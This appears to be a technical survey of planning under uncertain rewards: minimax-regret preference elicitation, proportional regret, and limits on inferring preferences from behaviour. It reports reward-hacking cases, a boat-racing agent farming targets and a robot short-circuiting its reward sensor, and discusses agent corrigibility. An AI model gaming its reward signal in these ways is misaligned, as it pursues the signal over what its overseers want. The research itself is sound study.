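Suppose one reward has a gap of 9 and its state-action pair has a frequency of 0.1, while another has a gap of 4 and a frequency of 2.5. The "halve largest gap" strategy selects the first reward for the next question because its gap is larger. The "current solution" strategy multiplies each gap by its frequency, which gives scores of 0.9 and 10, so it selects the second. Each score is the most that uncertainty about that reward can change the policy's value. Halving the first gap reduces this uncertainty in value by at most 0.45, while halving the second reduces it by 5.

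The witness's frequencies matter because a policy can incur regret by avoiding something good. In the example with policies A, S and B, the best mixture never uses B, although B causes its regret under r₂. A planner that used only the mixture's frequencies would not ask the user about a reward that only B collects. Regan and Boutilier's 2011 paper prints the score with f alone, which would miss such rewards. The 2009 formula seems safer to copy.

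Regan and Boutilier also propose a way to measure directly how far a question will reduce regret, which neither rule does. The planner computes the minimax regret that would remain after each possible answer, then chooses the question with the smallest worst-case remaining regret. In the flat, asking whether k is at least 0.5 leaves a regret of 2.86 after a yes and 3.21 after a no. Asking whether h is at least 0.5 leaves 3.41 after a yes and 3.10 after a no. The question about k is better because it guarantees a reduction of 1.52 instead of 1.32. But with 50 unknown rewards and one possible yes-or-no question about each, the planner would have to solve 100 minimax-regret problems before every question, whereas the current-solution rule reuses the one it has already solved.

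Even an exact measure can mislead a planner that looks only one question ahead. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* points out that some information has value only as part of a sequence. Suppose one route is worth 7, and another passes through two places whose rewards are each 0 or 4 with equal probability. If the planner learns that one of them is 4, the second route's expected value rises to 6, which is still less than 7. If it learns that both are 4, it can earn 8. Neither question alone can change the decision, so a planner that values them one at a time will ask neither. The current solution strategy avoids this problem because it keeps asking until regret is low enough, whether or not the next answer helps by itself.

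### Results with simulated users

Regan and Boutilier first tested the loop on 20 random MDPs, each with ten states and five actions, and so 50 unknown rewards. With current solution, regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward. Much uncertainty about the rewards remained. Many of them evidently had little effect on the choice of policy, and the rule didn't select them for questions. Halve largest gap also worked, but current solution needed only half as many questions to reach zero regret.

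The second test used the two-server problem, which has 900 state-action pairs. Regret was almost zero after 200 questions. Each question concerns a single pair, so the planner asked about at most 200 of them. Regan and Boutilier also report that minimax regret is in practice a much better guide to elicitation than maximin. This makes sense because a policy's lowest value doesn't measure how much better another policy might do, so maximin gives little guidance on which rewards to ask about.

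In all these tests, a program that knew the true reward function played the user and always answered correctly. That is realistic for the servers, where the user would be a program that calculates how well each server performs, and 200 questions would be 200 calculations. For people, the tests show how many correct answers the planner needs, but not whether a person could answer 200 questions about gambles correctly and consistently, or whether she would give up after 20.

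### Asking about additive rewards

The hand-washing assistant is the more demanding case, because a caregiver has to supply the rewards. In the 2011 test described earlier, Regan and Boutilier needed about 12 questions to cut the limit on the user's loss to a fifth of its initial value. Finding the optimal policy took about 60, or five for each of the model's 12 unknowns. About four-fifths of the questions were therefore spent removing the last fifth of the regret, which is a good reason to choose a threshold above zero.

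Five questions per unknown is more than the random MDPs needed, probably because each unknown here affects a great many state-action pairs. The penalty for a delay, for example, applies at all 14 steps. The planner can ignore a reward in some parts of a random MDP, but not a penalty that every policy is likely to incur, so it can skip few of the unknowns here. The additive form still greatly reduces the number of questions overall, since 60 are enough to settle a problem with 3,012 state-action pairs.

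An additive reward also permits simpler questions. Decision analysts usually measure an additive function in two stages. In the first, they vary one attribute at a time and hold the others fixed. Let u(d) be the contribution of a delay d, with u = 0 for the longest delay and u = u* for no delay. The caregiver might choose between a certain delay of two and a lottery with a 60% chance of no delay and a 40% chance of the longest. If she prefers the certain delay, then u(2) ≥ 0.6u*. This inequality is still linear because 0.6 is a known constant, so the feasible set remains a polytope. In the second stage, she compares attributes, perhaps by judging whether avoiding the longest delay matters more than avoiding a call to the caregiver. Most of the questions involve only one attribute, which helps because people have trouble weighing more than five or six at once.

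Regan and Boutilier also developed exact and approximate algorithms for computing robust policies when rewards are additive. For users whose preferences are not quite additive, they proposed, as future research, adding a bonus for a particular combination of features, such as a car being both red and fast. The planner would then minimise its maximum regret over the possible combinations as well as the possible rewards.

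### Are bound queries too hard for people?

*Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* objects that bound queries can be cognitively difficult to answer. The standard gamble only partly meets this objection, because it replaces judgements about numbers with judgements about probabilities, and people are not reliable at those either. *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty* cites strong evidence from psychology that people systematically depart from expected utility. It shows that the standard elicitation process can be incompatible with cumulative prospect theory, which describes human choices under risk more accurately.

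For example, suppose an outcome has a true reward of 0.45, and the user treats a 50% chance as if it were 40%. When the planner offers her a choice between that outcome and an even lottery over the best and worst outcomes, she values the lottery at 0.40 and takes the certain outcome. The planner records that the reward is at least 0.5, which excludes her true reward function from the feasible set. She would give the same answer if asked again.

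Comparisons between courses of action avoid lotteries of this kind. In the flat, the planner needed five bound queries to establish that the hall policy was optimal, when a single comparison of the two policies would have been enough. But a policy for the hand-washing assistant specifies an action in hundreds of states, and few caregivers could hold two such policies in mind. Regan and Boutilier think trajectories may be easier to compare. They also propose comparing frequencies for one feature at a time. A caregiver might say whether she prefers six gentle prompts with one call or two gentle prompts with two calls, and her answer would directly show how she trades prompts against calls.

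### Interactive value iteration

Weng and Zanuttini build comparison queries into the planning algorithm. Ordinary value iteration finds the best action in each state when one step remains, then when two remain, and so on until the values settle. In their interactive version, the planner is given only the order of the possible rewards, so it records the value of each action as a list of discounted amounts of each reward. When the inequalities it has collected don't determine which of two lists is worth more, it queries the user.

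In the flat, suppose the planner knows only that 0 < k < h, and the owner's true rewards are k = 0.6 and h = 1. With one step left, a robot in the kitchen should stay, because k is more than 0. With two steps left, staying is worth 1.9k and moving is worth 0.9h. Knowing that k < h doesn't settle which is better, so the planner asks, and the owner prefers staying. With three steps left, the choice is between 2.71k for staying and 1.71h for moving. She prefers moving, so k is at most 0.63h. For every longer horizon, the choice depends only on whether k is more than 0.9h. Her second answer already rules that out, so the planner asks no more questions.

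The weakness of the original method is that it can ask unnecessary questions. The owner's first answer, for example, did not affect the long-run policy. Weng and Zanuttini prove that the number of questions is at most polynomial in the size of the MDP, but the planner asks whenever it cannot rank two lists, even if the answer will soon be irrelevant. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* tests three remedies. The planner first works out the lists for all the actions, in case one of them beats the rest without a question. It then picks the question that most evenly splits 5,000 reward functions sampled from the feasible set. It also tolerates small errors in the early rounds, when a wrong choice does little harm, and gradually reduces the tolerance towards zero. The table shows the average number of questions over 20 runs as the remedies are added one at a time.

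| Version | Two servers | Hand-washing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 188.65 | 169.85 |
| Wait for all actions | 108.9 | 114.7 |
| Also ask the most informative question first | 86.9 | 77.85 |
| Also tolerate small early errors | 66.3 | 71.2 |

On random MDPs with 300 states and ten kinds of reward, the number of questions fell from about 120 to about 40. This number depended much more on how many kinds of reward there were than on how many states. In a preliminary trial on an MDP with 50 states, the planner postponed its questions over three steps at a time and needed only about 25. However, the number of lists it must keep can grow very quickly.

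Interactive value iteration's 66 and 71 comparisons can't fairly be set against Regan and Boutilier's 200 and 60 bound queries. The servers and the hand-washing assistant are close to the problems they used, but interactive value iteration starts with the complete order of the rewards. With ten kinds of reward, there are about 3.6 million possible orders, and finding the right one takes at least 22 yes-or-no questions in the worst case. The method also doesn't compute maximum regret, so a user who stops halfway through has a policy but no bound on its regret. Regan and Boutilier's planner can give her that bound after every answer.

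These comparisons may not be easy either. The amounts come from discounting and averaging over chance, so the robot's owner would have to choose between, say, 1.9 units of kitchen cleaning and 0.9 units of hall cleaning. That seems harder than the usual example of judging whether receiving r₁ and r₃ is as good as receiving r₂ twice. With ten kinds of reward, each side could list ten such amounts. The claim that people find this easier than bound queries is plausible for short lists, but the experiments did not test it because they used simulated tutors.

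### Advice about actions

A user might also watch the planner's policy and say what she would do differently. Benavent and Zanuttini (2018) tested this kind of advice in *An Experimental Study of Advice in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*. In its simplest form, the user names the best action in a state, and the planner keeps only the reward functions that make that action optimal there. The remaining reward functions may not form a polytope, because whether an action is optimal depends on what the best policy does afterwards. The planner can still handle them by setting the switch I(s, a) to 1 in the mixed-integer program that finds the witness. This forces the adversary to choose rewards that make the advised action optimal.

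In a second form, the user also names the outcome she is hoping for. A driver might tell a navigation system to take the longer road because she wants to see a canyon, although rain could hide it. If the system knew only that she preferred the road, it might switch back to the shorter one immediately. Once it knows her aim, it can stay on the scenic road as far as the canyon. Benavent and Zanuttini define the hoped-for outcome s′ as the one that maximises this quantity, where V(s′) is its value to her and V_min is the value of the worst state:

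P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + (1 − P(s′ | s, a)) V_min

In a lottery with a 1/4 chance of 100, a 1/2 chance of 10, and otherwise nothing, the user is hoping for the 100, because it contributes 25 to the expected value and the 10 contributes 5. If the top prize were 15, it would contribute 3.75, and she would be hoping for the 10. The planner would advise her to play in both cases, but it can learn something about the prizes from which one she says she is hoping for.

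They compared advice with bound queries in 50 simulations on random MDPs with 20 to 50 states, where two-thirds of the states had unknown rewards. They used both of Regan and Boutilier's rules to choose which states to ask about, for ten rounds. Bound queries were much better at reducing maximum regret, while advice was much better at reducing the actual regret under the user's true rewards. The planner can therefore lower maximum regret considerably without choosing a much better policy for this particular user, and it can find a good policy without being able to prove that it is good. Ten rounds is a short test for bound queries, though, because these MDPs had between 13 and 33 unknown rewards. Regan and Boutilier needed nearly two questions per unknown reward to bring maximum regret to zero, at which point actual regret must also be zero.

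Benavent and Zanuttini report that maximum regret was higher with advice than without it. This is puzzling, because correct advice only removes reward functions from the feasible set, so it cannot raise the minimax regret. They measured maximum regret from a random starting state but actual regret from a fixed one. If the planner optimised for the fixed state, it was not minimising the maximum regret they plotted, which could explain the result.

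Asking for advice one piece at a time was usually efficient. On the random MDPs, fewer than ten pieces gave better results than an average of 17 recommended actions given all at once, because the user gave each new piece in response to the planner's latest policy. The exception was a diamond-shaped problem in which every shortest route to the goal crosses one state of unknown reward. Both rules kept choosing states near the current route and rarely uncovered a better route. Giving all the advice at once, including the outcomes the user hoped for, worked far better on this problem.

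The simulated adviser always knew the optimal action, but a real user may not. Benavent and Zanuttini define a weaker kind of advice for such users, who only have to name an action at least as good as the planner's. That seems more reasonable to ask of someone with a general idea of what she wants.

### Wrong and uncertain answers

All these methods assume that every answer is correct, so a wrong answer to a bound query always removes the true reward function from the set. If a user has an independent 1% chance of answering each question wrongly, she has a 45% chance of making at least one mistake in 60 questions and an 87% chance in 200. Some of these mistakes would not change the policy, but the planner's guarantee would no longer hold. Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work.

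They did consider users who are not sure. Regan and Boutilier suggest treating "I don't know" as evidence that the reward is close to the bound:

b − δ ≤ r(s, a) ≤ b + δ

When a user compares two policies, "I don't know" would mean that their values differ by at most δ. This can make "I don't know" the most informative answer. If a reward lies between 0 and 1, a yes to a bound of 0.5 leaves an interval of width 0.5, while "I don't know" with δ = 0.1 leaves one of width 0.2. Interpreting the answer this way is reasonable if the user has thought about the question and finds the two options about equally good. If she didn't understand the question or has never considered it, her reward could be anywhere in the original interval, and the planner would do better to ignore her reply.

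The planner can guard against slips by asking each question three times and accepting the majority answer. With a 1% error rate, this reduces the chance of any wrong conclusion over 60 questions to about 2%, but it triples the user's work and doesn't correct misunderstandings or distorted probabilities, which produce the same wrong answer every time. The planner could instead loosen each inequality, so that a yes to "is r(s, a) at least b?" means only that r(s, a) ≥ b − ε. This keeps the true reward function in the feasible set as long as the user's mistakes are smaller than ε. However, each answer then leaves half the old gap plus ε, so the gap can never shrink below 2ε. With ε = 0.1, the planner could never narrow k to a range smaller than 0.2. Since the kitchen policy has a frequency of 10, its value would remain uncertain by at least 2 no matter how many questions the owner answered.

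Halpern and Leung's weighted regret would avoid this floor, because later answers could outweigh a mistake. But the planner would need a model of how often people answer wrongly and in what way, and simulated users who never make mistakes provide no data for building one.

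## What happens when the feasible set is very large?

Questions help because each answer shrinks the feasible set, but a planner may have to choose a policy while the set still contains almost every reward function. Minimax regret then offers very little. If the set contains a reward function and its opposite, every policy incurs at least half of the possible loss under one of them.

### A reward function and its reversal

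Take a reward function r whose rewards all lie between 0 and 1, and let its reversal r⁻ give each state-action pair the reward 1 − r(s, a). Every policy's frequencies add up to the same total T, which is 10 in the robot's flat. A policy worth f · r under r is therefore worth T − f · r under the reversal, and the best policy for r is the worst for r⁻. If Best and Worst are the highest and lowest values that any policy has under r, the two regrets are:

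Regret(f, r) = Best − f · r
Regret(f, r⁻) = (T − Worst) − (T − f · r) = f · r − Worst

The two regrets add up to Best − Worst, whatever f is. The larger one is therefore at least (Best − Worst)/2, so no policy can have a maximum regret below that.

Policies A, S and B are worth 10, 4 and 0 under r₁, and 0, 6 and 10 under its reversal. If these are the only two feasible reward functions, the maximum regret is 10 for A and B and 6 for S. Randomizing over the policies lowers it to 5, the minimax regret, and every mixture worth exactly 5 under r₁ achieves this. One such mixture chooses A and B with equal probability, and another chooses S with probability 5/6 and A otherwise. The first always yields either 10 or 0, while the second usually yields 4 or 6, depending on the reward function, but minimax regret gives no reason to prefer either.

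Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove a version of this bound for an agent that receives reward signals that may be wrong as it acts. In one boat-racing game, an agent got a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. Everitt and colleagues model such errors with a corruption function, which determines the signal the agent sees in each state, given the true reward there.

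Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The states and actions are finite in number.
- Rewards depend only on the state, and take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1.
- The agent's score is the undiscounted sum of true rewards over a fixed number of steps.
- The candidates include every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function.

Under these assumptions, every policy's maximum regret is at least half that of the worst policy. This includes policies that adjust to the signals, because the signals carry no usable information. For any true reward function and corruption function, there is a second pair in which the true rewards are reversed and the corruption cancels the change. The agent sees the same signals and behaves the same way in both cases, so the sum above applies.

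Everitt and colleagues give the example of a house robot that gets the maximum signal by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its sensor. The false signal may be the one it gets in the shower or the one it would get for baking cakes instead. They remark that the theorem is not surprising, since allowing every corruption function removes any connection between the signal and the true reward. They use the theorem to argue that designers need to specify how the two are related.

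### Many options make it worse

Minimax regret is at least half of the possible loss, and it can be much higher. Suppose the planner must choose one of m options, and the reward of each could be anything from 0 to 1. If the planner chooses option i with probability pᵢ, the adversary maximizes regret by giving a reward of 1 to the option with the lowest probability and 0 to all the others. The maximum regret is therefore 1 minus the lowest pᵢ. The lowest probability can't be higher than 1/m, so the planner does best by choosing every option with equal probability, which gives a minimax regret of 1 − 1/m. This is 0.5 for two options, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred.

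| Policy with 100 options | Maximum regret |
|---|---|
| Always choose option 1 | 1 |
| Choose evenly among 99 options and never the last | 1 |
| Choose option 1 with probability 0.9 and the rest evenly | 0.999 |
| Choose evenly among all 100 options | 0.99 |

Every policy scores between 0.99 and 1, so the rule barely separates the best policy from the worst.

The same thing happens in the robot's flat. When moving is worth nothing and cleaning either room is worth between 0 and 1, the minimax regret is 4.74 out of a possible 10. If the rewards for moving can also be anywhere from 0 to 1, it rises to 6.33. The best policy then randomises among cleaning the kitchen, cleaning the hall and shuttling between them, each with a probability between 29% and 37%. The robot has a one in three chance of never cleaning anything, because the feasible set now includes reward functions that value moving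 more than cleaning.

When the policies are so nearly tied, a little information can change the planner's choice completely. Suppose the planner learns that option 1 is worth at least 0.02. Always choosing option 1 now has a maximum regret of 0.98, which is lower than the planner can achieve by randomising. It therefore commits to option 1, which may be almost worthless. In general, the planner commits to a known option once its guaranteed reward exceeds 1/(m − 1), a threshold that falls as the number of unknown alternatives grows.

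Stoye (2007), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Incomplete Data and Many Treatments*, found the same contrast between two options and many. He studied a planner who assigns people to treatments without full data on how well the treatments work. When there are two treatments, minimax regret typically divides people between them, but with three or more it may give everyone the same treatment, even if none of the others is clearly worse. The even split among m options therefore depends on the planner knowing equally little about each.

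*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) studies cases where even unlimited data would leave the effects of a treatment uncertain. When this uncertainty is severe enough, infinitely many rules attain the minimax regret, and all of them sometimes randomise. This resembles the tie among mixtures of A, S and B above. The paper singles out the rule that randomises least often and shows that it can outperform the others, so a decision-maker facing such ties needs a second criterion.

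A very large set also makes it hard to choose questions. With 100 options, the planner might ask whether option 1 is worth at least 0.5. A yes reduces the minimax regret from 0.99 to 0.5, but a no leaves it at 0.9899. A planner that judges questions by the worst answer would see almost no value in asking this about any option. If every answer is no, the planner needs 98 answers to reduce its maximum regret to 0.5.

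### Regret as a proportion of what is at stake

These bounds compare a planner's loss with the largest possible loss, but the size of a loss depends on the units of reward. Rescaling a reward function can change the planner's choice without changing the user's preferences, as the earlier example of doubling r₂ showed.

Alexander Turner discusses this issue and Regan and Boutilier's method in an appendix to his 2022 thesis. One existing remedy, relative regret, divides the regret by the value of the best policy. Rescaling the rewards doesn't change relative regret, but adding a constant to them does. Under r₂, A is worth 1 and the best policy is worth 5, so A's relative regret is 0.8. Adding 1 to every reward adds 10 to both values, and A's relative regret falls to 4/15, or about 0.27.

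Turner instead divides the regret by the gap between the best and worst policies:

Proportional regret = (Best − f · r) / (Best − Worst)

This is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst. If all policies are equally good, Turner sets it to 0. A shift cancels out in both the numerator and the denominator, and a change of scale multiplies both by the same number. The table shows which of A, S and B a planner that doesn't randomise would choose under each measure.

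| Measure to minimise in the worst case | Original r₂ | All rewards under r₂ doubled | 1 added to every reward under r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | A | S | A |
| Relative regret | S | S | A |
| Proportional regret | S | S | S |

Turner then proves a stronger version of the half-regret bound. Suppose the feasible set contains a reward function R, under which some policies are better than others, and also contains −mR + b for some positive m and some b. Then every policy has a proportional regret of at least 1/2 under at least one reward function in the set. Shifting and positive rescaling don't change proportional regret, so −mR + b can be treated as −R. Reversing the rewards swaps the best and worst policies, which turns a proportional regret of x into 1 − x, and at least one of these must be 1/2 or more.

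Unlike Everitt and colleagues' theorem, this one needs only one reversed pair and allows discounting. Turner also shows that the condition holds whenever the set lets every state's reward vary freely over the same interval, however narrow, as long as the agent has a meaningful choice. If we know only that each reward lies between 0.50 and 0.51, the absolute regret is tiny, but the planner may still lose at least half of what is at stake.

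Whether that matters depends on the units. If the rewards are in dollars, a user may reasonably not care about losing half a cent, so absolute regret is the better measure. Proportional regret treats every reward function as equally important, whether the policies differ by a cent or by a million dollars. It is more suitable when nobody can say how the units of different reward functions compare.

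Proportional regret also has two drawbacks that ordinary regret doesn't. The first is that adding a terrible policy can change the planner's choice. Suppose we add a policy worth 0 under r₁ and −35 under r₂. The gap under r₂ grows from 4 to 40, so A's proportional regret there falls from 1 to 0.1, and the planner switches from S to A. This can't happen with ordinary regret, because a new policy changes the regret of the others only if it is the best under some reward function.

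Second, proportional regret is harder to compute, because its maximum can occur between the corners of the feasible set, whereas the maximum of ordinary regret always occurs at a corner. An even mixture of A and B has a proportional regret of 0.5 under both r₁ and r₂. But under the reward function that puts weight 2/7 on r₁ and 5/7 on r₂, A and B tie as the worst policies and S is the best, so the mixture's proportional regret is 1. A method that checks only the corners would give 0.5 as the maximum.

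### What behaviour can rule out

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observing a person's behavior excludes no reward functions from the feasible set unless the observer assumes something about how rational the person is.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function and a decision procedure, which turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy. For any policy and any reward function, some decision procedure turns that reward function into that policy, such as one that ignores the rewards and always produces the same policy. If the observer allows every decision procedure, then every reward function remains possible, however long she watches. The feasible set still contains each reward function and its reversal, so they can apply Everitt and colleagues' bound.

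If the planner assumes that the impatient owner acted optimally by staying in the kitchen, it can rule out 45% of the possible rewards. If it allows for a shortfall of 2.1, it can rule out 26%, and if it allows for a shortfall of 9, the most that staying in the kitchen can lose, it can rule out none. How much the planner learns from her behaviour therefore depends on how badly it assumes she might be choosing.

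Other assumptions narrow the set much further. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) writes out the feasible set for three models of behaviour. If the person acts optimally, each reward function in the set has one free number for each state and one that can't be positive for each action she doesn't take. If she chooses noisily according to either of two standard formulas, only the free number for each state remains. These numbers add the same amount to the value of every policy, because of the balance condition on frequencies, so all the remaining reward functions rank the policies identically. A planner that knew her exact choice probabilities would therefore have no regret, although nearly all of that precision comes from the assumed formula.

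### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists often deal with too many possible explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Three absurd explanations are about as short as a description of the behaviour itself:

- The person has no preferences, and her decision procedure simply produces what she does.
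- She gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She dislikes whatever she does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A sensible explanation would also have to describe her biases. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes a lot of extra information, because people's judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and individuals, and even with the order in which questions are asked. They acknowledge that this part of the argument is mostly qualitative. One objection is that the shortest description of a person's behaviour might still rely on her real preferences, in which case the sensible explanation would be among the simplest.

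That objection doesn't help with reversals. A person who sensibly pursues R behaves the same way as someone who has the reward function −R and always acts against it. Describing the second person takes only two extra minus signs, so we can't reliably use simplicity to tell them apart.

Critics have replied that the same argument would apply to physics, where anyone could reverse two parts of a theory so that the changes cancel, yet preferring simple theories works well. But a physicist who wants only predictions can use either version, because both predict the same things. A robot that learns a person's reward function, however, will act on it, and its policy under R would be the opposite of its policy under −R. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes the same distinction between attributing preferences to people to predict their behaviour and doing so to satisfy those preferences.

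Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which both explanations are plausible. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and think that four tens are unlikely, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think that his confidence means he has them. For this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. An observer could learn more by watching what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, but only by assuming that she then acts in her own interest.

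Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions, because observation alone cannot supply them. People routinely agree about what others want, so they must share many of these assumptions. The theorem therefore shows that a designer has to build some of them into the system, not that learning preferences is hopeless.

### Which restrictions help?

It is fairly easy to make Turner's theorem inapplicable. A convex set that contains both R and −mR + b also contains a weighted average of them in which R cancels out, leaving a constant reward function that makes all policies equally good. Conclusive evidence that the user isn't indifferent therefore rules out every such reversed pair. For example, if the planner learns that option 1 is better than option 2 by at least 0.1, no constant reward function is feasible and the theorem no longer applies.

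However, the regret can remain almost as high. With 100 options, the planner's best choice is now option 1, which is worth at least 0.1, but another option could still be worth 1, so the minimax regret has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.9. To get a useful guarantee, the planner needs a policy that does reasonably well under every remaining candidate, and excluding reversals does not ensure that one exists.

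Knowing the signs of the rewards has a similarly limited effect. In the flat example, cleaning is never bad and moving is worth nothing under any reward function in the original feasible set, so the set excludes reversed pairs. Its minimax regret is 4.74, just under half of the largest possible regret of 10. The lowest maximum proportional regret is exactly 1/2, because the owner might care only about the kitchen or only about the hall.

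Limits on the trade-offs are more useful. If neither room's cleaning is worth more than twice the other's, the robot can reduce its maximum proportional regret to about 0.25 by choosing the kitchen policy with 55% probability and the hall policy otherwise. In the hand-washing model, a designer can say that finishing the task is good and delay is bad, but planning also requires a rough idea of how much delay is worth one call to the caregiver. An additive reward helps here because it has only 12 unknowns, so a few limits on their ratios can cover thousands of state-action pairs.

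*Reward Compatibility* (2025) shows that the feasible set can't be estimated efficiently from behaviour when there are very many states, even with the structure of a linear MDP, where a short list of known features determines the rewards and transitions. Large sets also require more computation, because the number of potentially optimal policies grows quickly with the number of unknown rewards.

Everitt and colleagues limit how many signals can be false. Suppose an agent can reach and stay in any of 100 states, high rewards are common, and at most two states give false signals. A Bayesian agent that maximises its expected true reward can still do almost as badly as possible. Once it has seen every signal, it settles on the state that looks best to it. The same signals are consistent with a world in which that state is the worst and the worst-looking state is the best. In that world, its regret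 is 0.99 per step.

Everitt and colleagues get a much better guarantee by making the agent less selective. A quantilising agent picks a state at random from all states whose signal is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.86, its long-run regret is at most 0.26 per step in the same conditions, because most of the states above the threshold must be uncorrupted. If only one state in a thousand could be corrupt, the bound would be 0.06. A minimax-regret planner with the same information could do at least as well, because it could choose the quantilising agent's policy. Limiting how many states can be corrupt is therefore enough to make worst-case planning useful here, even though it excludes no particular reward for any single state.

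The limit on false signals helps even more if the agent can learn about a state without being in it. The robot in the shower could ask somebody in the kitchen whether showering is worthwhile. If at most two states distort what the agent observes, reports about the shower from five different states are enough to identify its true reward, because at least three of them are correct. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can then learn the true rewards, and its average regret falls to zero.

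Regan and Boutilier's questions have this advantage too, because a user can judge an outcome before the agent has tried it. But neither five reports nor repeated questions can correct a misjudgement that the user makes every time.

### Is anyone really so ignorant?

A set containing every reward function poorly describes what most designers know. Someone building a hand-washing assistant, for example, knows that the caregiver doesn't want the task to take as long as possible. The theorems apply to a planner that has no such information, but Regan and Boutilier's planner can ask the user for it. Turner's bound applies only if the agent can't learn more about what the user wants, and he treats the case of later correction separately.

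Large uncertainty is more realistic for the parts of a problem that the designer hasn't thought about. A cleaning robot's designer may have good limits on the value of clean floors, but none on the value of a letter left on the floor or a half-finished jigsaw puzzle. If the model includes actions that affect these things, the rewards for those actions could be almost anything. A planner with a few well-understood options and many unfamiliar ones is in much the same position as the one whose only information was that option 1 was worth at least 0.02. Minimax regret may lead it to choose a familiar option, but the guarantee will be weak, because any of the unfamiliar options could have been far better.

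Using another decision rule would not supply the missing information. A Bayesian who considers every reward between 0 and 1 equally likely, independently for each of 100 options, expects 0.5 from every option and so has no reason to prefer one. Her expected regret is 0.49 whichever she chooses. Replacing the set of reward functions with a set of priors does not help either. Turner proves that, if every prior over the set is allowed, the worst expected proportional regret equals the worst proportional regret under any single reward function.

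A designer can improve the guarantee by shrinking the set, but every restriction risks excluding the user's true reward function, as happened with the impatient owner. If the set excludes that function, the lower maximum regret is falsely reassuring. A maximum regret of 0.99 at least accurately shows that the planner knows too little to choose well.

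## What if the agent cannot learn more before it must act?

Regan and Boutilier's planner can ask the user about any state-action pair before it acts. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns about rewards only where it currently is, so it must trade off exploring to learn more against exploiting what it already knows. Regan and Boutilier note that their planner doesn't face this trade-off, because questions use up some of the user's patience but none of the agent's actions. If the user is away, or doesn't yet know what she wants, the agent may have to act before it gets answers. How much it benefits from information it gets later then depends on what it can still undo.

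### What waiting costs

Suppose an agent must choose one of ten options and can never switch. Each option gives its own unknown reward, between 0 and 1, at every step. The discount factor is 0.95, and values are scaled so that an option that gives a reward of 1 at every step from the start has a total value of 1.

If the user reveals the rewards before the agent acts, the agent picks the best option and has no regret. If the agent never learns anything, the minimax regret is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, by the bound for equally unknown options. In an intermediate case, information arrives while the agent is acting. If the agent can wait one step, earning nothing, and then learn the rewards, it gets the best option one step late. The delay multiplies that option's value by 0.95, so the agent loses at most 0.05.

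Waiting t steps adds at most 1 − γᵗ to regret. With ten options, waiting has a lower maximum regret than acting immediately as long as the answer comes within 44 steps. With two options, acting immediately has a maximum regret of only 0.5, so the answer must come within 13 steps.

These figures assume that the planner knows when the answer will come. If it doesn't, the worst case is that the answer never comes. An agent that waits five steps and then picks at random has a maximum regret of 0.92, slightly worse than the 0.9 from picking at random immediately. A strict minimax-regret planner would therefore not wait, even though an answer within five steps would limit its loss to 0.23. Most people would accept the extra 0.02, but the planner can't justify that choice without some idea of how likely an answer is.

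The agent can't learn by trial here either, because trying an option means committing to it. If it also has no safe way to wait, an answer that arrives one step later comes after the agent has committed, so the minimax regret is still 0.9.

### When the first move is irreversible

In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) assumes that after t steps, a supervisor can replace the agent's policy with the best one for the true reward function. He calls this perfect corrigibility. He shows that even under this generous assumption, worst-case regret often can't be made small.

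Suppose the agent must choose between two one-way doors. The left door leads to option 1. The right door leads to a corridor, from which the agent can choose any of the other nine options a step later. The user reveals the true rewards while the agent is in the corridor.

If the agent goes left, its maximum regret is 0.95, reached when option 1 has reward 0 and one of the others has reward 1. If it goes right, its maximum regret is 1, reached when only option 1 has any reward. A minimax-regret planner that doesn't randomise therefore goes left, giving up nine options out of ten because the one-step delay makes them worth slightly less. If it can randomise, it goes left with probability 0.51, and its maximum expected regret falls to 0.49.

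Turner measures proportional regret, which divides the loss by the gap between the best and worst policies. On that measure both doors have a maximum regret of 1, the highest possible. In his own example, too, the first move is irreversible, some feasible reward functions favour one direction and others the opposite one, and the correction comes after the move. He concludes that every policy has a maximum regret of 1, whatever the discount factor and however soon the correction arrives. He must mean deterministic policies, since a coin toss between the doors lowers the maximum regret to 1/2. But 1/2 is also the lower bound for an agent that never learns anything, so the correction still doesn't improve the guarantee.

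After a correction, the agent can only choose among outcomes it can still reach. If the true reward function makes all of those outcomes equally bad, the best policy from that point on is no better than the worst. Worst-case regret doesn't measure how many options remain, and losing even one can make it high if that option could have been the best. It therefore doesn't reflect Turner's remark that one direction in his example intuitively destroys fewer options.

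The result changes if the agent can go back. Suppose that, during the first t steps, the agent stays in states from which it can certainly return to the start within k steps. Turner proves that its proportional regret is then at most

1 − γᵗ⁺ᵏ

for every possible reward function. To see why, compare the corrected agent with a slower one that first returns to the start and only then follows the best policy. Let G be the discounted reward that the slower agent collects before step t + k. From that step onwards it earns the optimal value, discounted by γᵗ⁺ᵏ, so its regret is (1 − γᵗ⁺ᵏ) × Best − G. Another policy could repeat those first t + k steps forever and earn G / (1 − γᵗ⁺ᵏ), so the worst policy earns no more than that. The gap between the best and worst policies is therefore at least Best − G / (1 − γᵗ⁺ᵏ), and dividing the regret by this gap gives the bound.

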